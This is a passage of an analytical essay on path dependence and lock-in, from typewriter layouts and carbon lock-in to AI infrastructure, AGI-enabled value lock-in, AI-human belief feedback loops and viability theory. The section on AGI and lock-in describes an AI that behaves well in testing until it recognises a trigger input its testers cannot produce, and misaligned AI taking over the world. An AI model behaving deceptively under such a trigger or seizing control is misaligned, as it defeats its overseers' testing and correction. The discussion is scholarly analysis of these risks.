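Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. They complain that evidence for the first two degrees, which is easy to find, makes the third sound more plausible than it is. If ten days of work really repaid the cost of learning Dvorak, someone should have made money from it. David's partial answer was that an employer who paid for the training could lose the typist to another firm. But this does not explain why ambitious typists did not learn Dvorak at their own expense.

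The history of video recorders is also a poor example of an inferior technology winning by luck. Sony began selling the Betamax in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording time. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead did not lock in the market, but that lead was small compared with the market still to come, so the case does not refute Arthur's model.

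Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that owners can prevent bad lock-in. The owner of a better technology can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. In an example adapted from Arthur's figures, with 100 adopters, the owner of the better option can profitably spend up to 2,090 units on these payments, and the owner of the worse one only 1,450. This works if the owner can foresee the benefits and collect enough of them. It works much less well when the technology harms outsiders, as leaded petrol did, because the buyer and the seller can both be content with it.

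Second-degree path dependence also matters for anticipatory governance. It involves mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, which are what worried Collingridge. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nobody can be blamed for failing to use knowledge that did not exist, but a society can still choose to pay for technologies that make such mistakes easier to correct.

### Reactors, fossil fuels and political institutions

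Lock-in can begin with a large early investment as well as with a trivial accident. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily to drive submarines. By the time civilian buyers appeared, light water had a long lead, and rival designs arrived too late to catch up.

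Light water's head start is easier to establish than its inferiority. The rivals never had the same money or operating experience, so any comparison depends on a guess about how good they would have become. In later work, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, Cowan modelled how such gaps arise. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so buyers tend to return to the one they know. A central planner might pay for more trials of the alternatives, since everyone would benefit from the results.

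Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 to explain why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels even though they knew about the environmental damage and had some affordable alternatives. He argued that technologies and institutions across the economy had grown up together and now supported each other. In the United States, for example, petrol taxes help to pay for highways, which encourage driving and so bring in more tax. The highways also create jobs, and businesses whose owners defend the highways. An inventor with a better engine has to compete with this entire system.

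There is good evidence for the individual parts of this system, such as power stations with decades of life left in them. It is harder to show that increasing returns keep the whole system in place, because cheap fuel and ordinary lobbying would also slow the change. The system can still be changed. Governments subsidised solar power while it was expensive, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and the cost of solar electricity fell by more than four-fifths in the 2010s. The subsidies worked by giving solar power increasing returns of its own, but they left most of the old power stations running.

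Paul Pierson, a political scientist, extended the argument to political institutions in the same year as Unruh's paper. He thought increasing returns would be even more common in politics than in markets, for four reasons:

- Political action usually pays off only if many others join in, so people gravitate to existing parties and movements.
- Laws bind everyone, so a dissatisfied citizen cannot simply choose another supplier.
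- People who hold power can change the rules to keep it.
- Politics has no clear equivalent of profit and loss, so mistakes are hard to see and to trace to a cause.

Politicians also tend to plan only as far as the next election, and constitutions are often designed to make rules hard to change. State pensions show how a policy can become hard to reverse. In many countries today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government switched to having each generation save for itself, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. The government's pension commitments also grow the longer the scheme runs.

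Pierson's account explains why reform gets harder, but a policy's persistence alone does not confirm that account. An old pension scheme may survive because voters like it. Even a scheme that is very hard to change matters much less than the long-run lock-in of a society's values or distribution of power.

### What AI could lock in

AI models seem unlikely to become locked in. In 2026, newer models have displaced leading ones within weeks. A business that uses a model over the internet can often change supplier by rewriting a little code, so a rival's head start is not the obstacle to a new model that it would be in Arthur's account.

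AI models are replaced often, but each new model tends to run in the same data centres, on chips from the same few suppliers, and to do much the same jobs in the same offices. Car makers also replace their models every few years, while the roads and petrol stations remain. Competition between models may increase dependence on AI as a whole, because it makes AI better and cheaper.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, counts path dependence among the ways AI could magnify environmental harm. It cites a McKinsey projection that world demand for data-centre capacity will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 by 2030. It also reports that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. These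 figures indicate fast growth, but they do not establish that anyone would be unable to change course.

AI chips go out of date within years, while a grid connection or a gas-fired power station can last for decades. If a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre, the plant may keep burning gas after the data centre has closed, in which case AI will have added to carbon lock-in.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes how finance and infrastructure could reinforce each other. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes more capable AI possible, and the hope of productivity gains attracts more finance. He warns that investment may run ahead of the gains, and that governance may come only after this pattern has become hard to change. He presents these as conceptual claims for later research to test.

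A financial crash would break the cycle of investment but would not necessarily remove what investors had built. Like the factory owner with her old machines, the buyer of a bankrupt data centre would have reason to run it as long as the income covered electricity and upkeep.

Herrera counts a system as infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Nvidia's chips come close to meeting this test for many developers, because programmers have spent years writing software for CUDA, the company's programming platform. A rival therefore has to offer good software as well as a good chip. This is plausibly a case of increasing returns, but the lock-in is not complete, since Google trains its leading models on chips of its own design.

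Countries that buy AI from abroad may face a harder problem. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, worry that African states are becoming more dependent on infrastructure designed elsewhere. They read 35 speeches and official statements, as well as the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. All the strategies strongly emphasised development, while technological dependence received little attention. These documents show what governments discuss in public, but do not measure how dependent they are. That would require figures on how much it would cost a ministry, and how long it would take, to move its data and services to another supplier.

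Common technical standards can reduce one form of lock-in while increasing another. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. A company that uses the protocol can change models more easily because it does not have to rebuild every connection. But as more software supports the protocol, the protocol becomes harder to replace, along with any security weaknesses in its design, even if companies can still switch suppliers.

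The most speculative kind of lock-in concerns the habit of delegating to AI without checking its work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who decide how far to rely on AI and how carefully to check it. Someone who finds few errors will sensibly check less. If many people do this, unchecked mistakes spread into shared records and reports.

Hila analyses the result as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A researcher who checks every AI-written summary loses an hour a day and still has to rely on colleagues who do not check theirs. Shared professional rules could change this by requiring everyone to spend the time checking. Hila treats such habits as stable but not permanent, because a run of visible errors could make people cautious again.

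Organisations could come to rely on AI in ways that are hard to reverse. Sydow et al. (2009) describe three stages through which self-reinforcing mechanisms move firms towards lock-in. An accounts department might begin by letting AI draft a few reports, then redesign jobs around the drafts and stop training new staff to write reports. Some years later it could still cancel the AI subscription, but it might have nobody left who could do the work or spot a mistake in it.

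This sequence is plausible, but Hila's argument is theoretical, and the framework of Sydow et al. predates today's AI. A firm could test its own dependence by having staff do a sample of the work without AI once a year and recording their time and errors. If both rose every year, even as the firm switched models, it would be growing dependent on AI without being tied to any one model.

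## Long-run lock-in of values and power

Some researchers worry about a kind of lock-in that would cover a whole civilisation and might last for millions of years. No outsider could repair it, whereas a firm that can no longer write its own reports can hire people who still know how. These researchers have had to redefine "lock-in", because the technological sense of the term refers to switching costs, which are not what they have in mind.

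Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most careful definition. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if both of these are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, there is much less uncertainty, because far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability.

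They attach no number to "notable" or "much less". For illustration, one can borrow entropy from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose four forms of world government are equally likely to prevail in the long run. The entropy is 2 bits, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. Then one side wins a war, the probabilities become 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, and the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. On this definition the war has locked in the form of government, even if the winners take another century to set it up. Whether a fall from 2 bits to 1.5 counts as lock-in would be arguable. The entropy would be the same whether the form of government with the 97 per cent probability was a democracy or a tyranny.

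Finnveden and colleagues base the probabilities on the view of an imagined observer, not on anyone's present opinion. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. A feature could therefore be locked in without anyone alive realising it, and people could feel sure about a feature that was still open.

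Under this definition, human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the scattering of independent groups across space if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about *value lock-in*, an event after which powerful actors, who might previously have ended up adopting many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Everyone else could go on disagreeing, as long as their disagreement had no effect on those in power. The lock-in need not last forever, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

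### Unable to leave, or unwilling

Finnveden and colleagues avoid defining lock-in as a state that a society cannot leave, although that definition seems more natural, because it depends on who is supposed to be able to change things. If engineers build an AI system that dislikes a certain change, for example, it is unclear whether the system "can" make that change. Toby Ord came close to this definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where he described lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change.

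William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularised the phrase "value lock-in", makes a related objection to defining lock-in as "a state one cannot leave". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he points out that rulers may keep a society the way they have shaped it indefinitely, even though they could change it whenever they liked. He considers this one of the central cases, but the definition excludes it.

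He also finds problems with defining lock-in as a state that is likely to persist. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which nothing stays the same for long. Or the United States might become the dominant world power instead of China. Its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still be quite different from the one that would have followed a Chinese victory.

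MacAskill therefore prefers *persistent path-dependence*. An effect meets this definition if it could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the distant future. He accepts Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in as the best available, but regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

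A drawback of the new term, "persistent path-dependence", is that it covers both cases where people cannot change course and cases where they will not, which call for different responses. Rulers who could change the law but do not want to may still respond to an argument, or die and leave the decision to someone else. If machines enforce the law whatever anyone wants, persuasion cannot change it. Anyone choosing a policy therefore still has to ask which case to expect.

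Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, had already complained that MacAskill's book mixed up different things under the older name "value lock-in". The complaint has some merit. Values could stop changing because one ruler defeats all the others, because people stop dying, or because everyone has thought the matter through and agrees. All three outcomes would be stable, but only a ruler's victory is plainly something to prevent.

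### The argument that AGI makes lock-in feasible

Past regimes that hoped to last forever have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove the main reasons for such failures. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has four steps:

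1. An institution could store its values without losing any information.
2. It could build AI systems that act on those values.
3. It could stop the systems' values from drifting as they learn.
4. It could keep disasters and enemies from disrupting it.

If all four are right, an institution with enough power could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Storing values looks like the easiest step. The writers of the Bible recorded too little of what they believed for anyone to know what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store an entire artificial mind that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, and run it whenever a hard case arose. Keeping several copies would protect the data. If each bit has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, a computer that keeps three copies and follows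 the majority reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent. The computer can then repair the damaged copies and repeat the process. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would also keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could damage them all.

But preserving data does not settle how to interpret them. Suppose the founders store the instruction to make decisions democratically, and a later society contains digital people who can copy themselves. The instruction does not specify whether each copy gets a vote. The stored mind would give an answer, but two equally faithful minds might give opposite ones. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could have one central interpreter decide and everyone follow. That would keep the institution united but would not make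 the decision predictable, and by their own definition a feature is not locked in while its outcome remains uncertain.

Acting on the founders' values requires a solution to the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would not have to be smarter than humans, and its values could differ slightly from the founders'. It would not have to compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban rival systems. The institution could also test the AI for as long as it liked.

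This last saving assumes that the institution is already dominant. A government or company still racing for dominance cannot spend decades studying one system, and the winner may come to power with AI that it does not fully control. Finnveden and colleagues also note that testing could miss an AI system that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot produce but it can easily recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal workings for hidden intentions. The necessary inspection methods do not exist yet, though AGI might help to develop them. They think failure at this step would probably lead to misaligned AI ruling the world, which would also be a form of lock-in, rather than to a return to ordinary politics.

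The systems would then have to keep their values while learning about a changing world. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they change as people learn. If AI is similar, an institution could regularly reset each system to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Less experienced copies could monitor the more experienced ones.

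All these methods need a way to tell drift from learning. If an AI system studies an issue for a year and then disagrees with its earlier self, it may have been corrupted, or it may have learned that it was wrong before. An institution that always sided with the earlier, less informed version would be very stable but would never correct a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a sufficiently fearful institution might ban philosophy and even halt technological progress. They also concede that honest moral inquiry might lead all institutions to similar conclusions from different starting points. In that case, only institutions that refused to inquire could lock in distinctive values.

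Disruption could come from nature or from other people. Ord estimates a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that natural disasters will end civilisation this century. At that rate, the risk would reach about 63 per cent over a million years, so a lasting institution would have to be much tougher than present-day humanity. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power would not depend on crops.

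To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI system to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's. Watching one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than most people earn. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and they expect AGI to make society much richer. They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space.

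This step depends mostly on the assumption that no rival exists. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called his own account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and identified competition between societies as the source of change that technology might not remove. Copying also gives less protection against an intelligent enemy than against an earthquake, because a thousand copies of one AI system all have the same weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain here about cybersecurity, and about whether a very centralised world would be open to attacks that a decentralised one could survive.

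They call the storage and disruption steps of the argument solid, but are less certain of the other two because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that lock-in could last a few million years on Earth, since a society could survive that long by stagnating completely. They claim that lock-in is feasible and leave open whether it is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they changed their minds.

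### From feasible to likely

MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that events in the lifetimes of people now alive will have effects of this kind. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

He supports it with several mechanisms in addition to institutions run by AGI:

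- **Immortality.** Rulers who do not age, or who copy themselves into software, need no successors.
- **Designed successors.** People could choose the values of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their children.
- **Self-modification.** A believer could make her own faith unshakeable.
- **Technological maturity.** Once people have invented nearly everything, new inventions can no longer upset the existing order.
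- **Concentrated power.** A world government or a single dominant country would face no outside pressure to change.
- **Strong defence.** If territory becomes far easier to defend than to attack, whoever first settles a star system may keep it indefinitely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes binding commitments as another route to lock-in. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, and the systems might go on enforcing it after both countries regretted it.

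These mechanisms vary in strength. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so immortality alone would change little. It would matter much more alongside loyal automated armies, which remove the generals who might stage a coup.

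Critics also question the view of history behind the argument. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls three of the claims involved contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity. MacAskill replies to a similar doubt with the example of a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The example shows that constant change in the past does not rule out stability later, but it gives no reason to expect that history will settle. The case for that depends on the mechanisms of lock-in.

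### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers might not need to start with the technology for permanent control. MacAskill describes a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure its power for the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, because a short period of power can grow into an indefinite one.

The arithmetic depends on how likely the government is to fail in each period. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, ten periods last 10,230 years. The table compares three assumptions about the risk of losing power, each starting at 10 per cent in the first period.

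| Risk of failure in each successive period | Chance of surviving ten periods | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 35% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the period's number) | 74% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% |

If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the chance of survival is multiplied by 0.9 each period and tends to zero. It also tends to zero in the middle row, though very slowly. A government has a chance of keeping power permanently only if the risk falls so fast that the risks of all the periods add up to a finite total. When the risk halves each period, the total is 20 per cent, and the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

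So the argument assumes that each period of power makes the next one safer, and by a large enough margin. Even the top row assumes a large improvement. A 10 per cent risk over 10 years is about 1 in 100 a year, while the same risk over the tenth period, which lasts 5,120 years, is about 1 in 50,000 a year. MacAskill's mechanisms give some reason to expect such an improvement, since surveillance and loyal AI might get better with practice. But the government's enemies would be learning too, and a fault shared by all its AI systems would not become less dangerous just because nobody had found it yet.

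The zero in the top row offers little reassurance, because under a constant 10 per cent risk in each period, the government still has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. That is long enough to count as lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues.

Holding power is also easier than preserving values. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it began to abandon Mao's economic policies within a few years of his death. MacAskill suggests that values can outlast their authors more loosely. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States led the world into the age of AGI and built those values into its institutions, the founders would have influenced the very long run without any technology for locking values in. Most constitutions do not last this long, and nobody in 1787 could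 have known that this one would.

### Beliefs that return to their source

A ruler could cause lock-in deliberately, but Finnveden and colleagues think values might also stabilise without much deliberate effort. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied one way this could begin. Language models learn from what people write, people absorb ideas from the models' output, and developers train the next models on what people write afterwards. They suggest that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs and become very confident in them. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which could happen on a far shorter timescale than millions of years.

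The analysis starts with a mathematical model in which one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. The users make their own noisy measurements, tell the AI what they believe, and receive its summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's report, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own information. The users mistakenly treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions.

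Imagine that the AI becomes more confident by one unit. Each user takes on λ₂ units of that confidence. The AI then hears from N − 1 users and takes λ₁ of what each one has gained, so the original unit comes back as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, early errors gain weight on every circuit faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. In simulations with the product set at 1.1, all 15 runs ended at a wrong answer.

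The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users' reports instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own information, however many users there were. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would pull beliefs back towards the truth.

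In a second test, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on four disputed questions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people knew it only as an expert. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four questions clustered near one end of the scale. On one question, opinions began in two opposing camps, averaging near the middle, and ended around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

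This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but not that it would do so among real people. The researchers told their simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The same model simulated every person, so the drift towards an extreme may also reflect that model's tendencies.

Evidence from real users is the most valuable part of the work, and the most mixed. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts people mentioned, picked out those to do with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. They tested two predictions:

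- **Variety falls over time.** It did among users of GPT-4. Among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose.
- **The trend turns downward when a new version of the model arrives.** It did so at all three changes of version in the data, on the researchers' main measure. Other measures gave a less clear result for one of the three.

They then looked at the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

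Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the model for different things when its abilities changed. The data also record only what people typed, and someone who asks a chatbot fewer questions about religion has not necessarily changed her beliefs. Even a proven loss of variety over one year would fall far short of irreversible lock-in. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run an experiment, which could settle some of these questions, since the companies could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and follow them for longer.

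### Whether lock-in can be good

Constitutions deliberately lock in rights, though on a human timescale. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the democratic order, and few people consider this harmful. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to secure some basic human rights for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to prevent later lock-in of bad values, since a tyrant could take over a society that is always open to change.

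But the same device has protected much worse things. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and forbade amending that rule before then. The people who wrote it included some of the most thoughtful politicians of their time.

MacAskill explains why people with any set of values can be tempted to lock them in. A democrat might think it reckless to leave open the chance that fascists will one day take over, and a fascist would reason the same way about democrats. Since the argument works equally well for every set of values, it cannot show that any of them deserves to be permanent.

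If later generations keep consenting to a political arrangement, that is ordinarily some evidence that the arrangement is good. It stops being evidence if the arrangement produced the people who consent. MacAskill expects that a future dictator's subjects might sincerely endorse the regime because someone designed them to.

One response is to lock in a way of making decisions instead of the decisions themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill similarly warned that locking in today's best guesses forever could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see. If some lock-in is going to happen anyway, he would prefer open-minded and "morally exploratory" values.

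This is more modest than locking in a complete moral code, but it is not neutral. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another post on Crooked Timber, argues that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. A devout person may believe she already knows the most important moral truths, and a society that required everyone to keep exploring would treat her deepest commitments as provisional.

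Someone also has to decide who takes part. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every running copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. If no AI system had a vote and some turned out to be conscious, the rule would permanently exclude beings whose interests mattered. Whoever wrote the voting rules would lock in much of the outcome, however open the later debates were.

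## Irreversibility and points of no return

Long-run lock-in is an extreme case of irreversibility. A change that nobody could undo for thirty years would still harm most people badly, and campaigners and officials call many such changes irreversible. The word can mean that reversing the change is physically impossible, that it would cost more than anyone could reasonably pay, or that the people in charge could reverse it but refuse to.

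*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) examines how environmental law uses the word "irreversible". On the ordinary reading, an effect is irreversible if restoring the earlier state is impossible, or at best extremely difficult, on the timescale that matters. Sunstein suggests that this makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Nobody can bring back people killed by air pollution, but foresters can often restore a lost forest, sometimes only at great expense. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming may be irreversible for practical purposes even though the gases eventually disappear. A claim that a change is irreversible is therefore incomplete unless it gives a cost and a period, since the loss of a forest may be irreversible within one parliament but reversible within a century.

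Sunstein's best example of unwillingness comes from a 1989 case before Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge. American law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they decide on it. Breyer considered the harm done when an agency decides first and does the study later. He pointed out that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to drop one they have barely begun. Demolition may still be possible when the study arrives, but hardly anyone will order it. Breyer thought courts should take this risk into account when deciding whether to halt the work.

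Unwillingness to undo a change overlaps with prohibitive cost, because a cost is prohibitive only relative to what someone would give up. Engineers can sometimes find a cheaper way to undo a change, and people can change their minds about undoing it, but neither will bring back an extinct species.

Sunstein also warns that almost anything counts as irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else, and every release of an AI model is irreversible in the same trivial sense. A regulator learns much more from the claim that nobody can recall the copies users have downloaded. Irreversibility alone also doesn't justify precaution. The change must be bad and fairly large as well, which is why losing a wisdom tooth, though permanent, doesn't call for a government policy.

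*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts as irreversible some losses that people can repair partly but not sufficiently. Some environmental philosophers would say that replacing a wild river with an artificial one causes such a loss, because they value the river partly for its history. Whether a society has returned to an earlier state can thus depend on what its members valued about that state.

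### Hysteresis: when removing the cause is not enough

A system shows *hysteresis* if its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In such a system, restoring the old conditions may not restore the old state.

Lakes that receive fertiliser from farms are a good example. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, use a model in which P is the concentration of phosphorus in the water and L is the inflow from the land. With the values they chose for illustration,

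rate of change of P = L − 0.7P + P⁸ / (1 + P⁸).

Phosphorus leaves the water at the rate 0.7P by flowing out of the lake or settling on the bottom. The last term is old phosphorus that the lake recycles into the water. Recycling is negligible while P is below about 0.6, but close to its maximum once P passes 1.5.

Suppose the inflow rises slowly. Solving for the points at which P stops changing shows that the lake stays clear until L reaches about 0.44. Recycling then takes over, and P climbs from about 0.7 to about 2. Cutting L back to 0.4 now barely lowers P. To clear the lake, farmers would have to cut L below about 0.02, roughly 96 per cent less than the level that tipped it. Between these two thresholds, P can settle at either of two levels. With L at 0.3, it settles at 0.43 in a lake that has never tipped and at 1.85 in one that has.

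This lake can physically be cleared, but doing so costs far more than protecting it would have, much as late subsidies cost more than early ones in Arthur's adoption model. In the example, a committee of farmers and local politicians also insists on an inflow of at least 0.1, because farming would otherwise become unsustainable. Because of that decision, and not the lake's natural hysteresis alone, a lake that has tipped never clears.

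### The viability kernel and the capture basin

To find out when it is too late to save the lake, Alvarez and colleagues use viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed it with several collaborators. It requires a description of the system's state, a rule for how the state changes, a list of available policies and a set of acceptable states. Two of its concepts matter here, and Aubin, in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, his lecture notes from 1999, defines both:

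- The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one policy keeps the system within the acceptable set forever.
- The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which at least one policy brings the system to that target in a finite time.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, write these definitions formally. In slightly simplified notation, with K for the acceptable set and C for the target,

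Viab(K) = {x₀ in K: some policy starting at x₀ keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0}

Capt(C) = {x₀: some policy starting at x₀ gives x(T) in C for some finite T}.

Viability requires only that some policy can keep the system within the set. Aubin contrasts this with *invariance*, under which every possible path stays within the set. A government whose country is inside the kernel can therefore still take it out of the set through bad policy. Outside the kernel, even the best available policy eventually fails, so the point of no return is the moment when the system leaves the kernel.

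That moment can come well before anything looks wrong because, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out, the kernel is usually smaller than the acceptable set. Alvarez and colleagues count the lake as acceptable while P is below 1.4. But even at the lowest permitted inflow, recycling exceeds the losses once P passes about 1.09. Between 1.09 and 1.4, the water is still clear enough for everyone on the committee, but no policy they allow can keep it that way. If the inflow is high, the point of no return comes at an even lower P, because farmers can reduce the inflow only so fast.

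### Sorting states by what policy can still do

In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) separated states that last unaided from states that need constant effort, a distinction that a viability kernel does not make. Their framework was meant for climate and sustainability policy. They picture humanity in a boat, where the current represents the course it would take without intervention and rowing represents policy. Sunny stretches of water are acceptable and dark ones are not. In some places the current is too strong to row against.

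They then classify each position by whether it is sunny, whether a boat there could stay in the sun, and whether the boat could reach a place where the crew could stop rowing for good. The table describes the main classes in plain words.

| Class | Present state | What policy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Acceptable | Nothing is necessary; the state stays acceptable by itself |
| Glade | Acceptable, but drifting | Reach a shelter without any bad period on the way |
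| Lake | Acceptable, but drifting | Hold on by constant effort, or reach a shelter by going through a bad period |
| Dark upstream | Unacceptable | Reach a shelter |
| Backwater | Acceptable, but drifting | Hold on by constant effort; no shelter is within reach |
| Eddy | Either | Return to acceptable states again and again, but never stay |
| Abyss | Either | Delay a permanent decline, but not prevent it |
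| Trench | Unacceptable | Nothing; there is no way back |

A society's current condition is a poor guide to its prospects. People in the dark upstream are badly off but can still reach lasting safety, while people in the sunny part of an abyss are comfortable now but will end up badly off whatever they do. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that the Earth may be in the dark upstream because it has already crossed some environmental limits.

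One example of a backwater is a "machine world", in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. Life there could be good indefinitely, but the old ecosystems would be gone, so people could never stop managing nature. An AI system that stayed safe only under permanent human supervision would put its overseers in a similar position.

The classes metaphorically called lakes present the hardest choice. Staying put avoids hardship but takes continued effort, and everyone is exposed if that effort fails. Moving to a shelter means accepting a bad period first. *A thought experiment on sustainable management of the earth system* (2018) describes a similar choice facing successive generations. Each can accept one generation of suffering, after which wellbeing is certain to be high, or pass the same choice to its children along with a continuing risk of permanent collapse. Kittel and colleagues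 add that in some lakes people must choose before a deadline, after which they no longer have both options.

The timing of a switch between policies also decided the outcome in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), where a program learned by trial and error to manage a simulated economy and climate. It succeeded by combining support for renewable energy with a period of low growth. The economy reached a shelter if enough knowledge of renewable energy had built up by the turning point, and otherwise ended up in a backwater.

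All these models are very simple. Heitzig and colleagues chose their examples for simplicity rather than realism, and left realistic models of the Earth to later work.

### An invented example: delegating public decisions to AI

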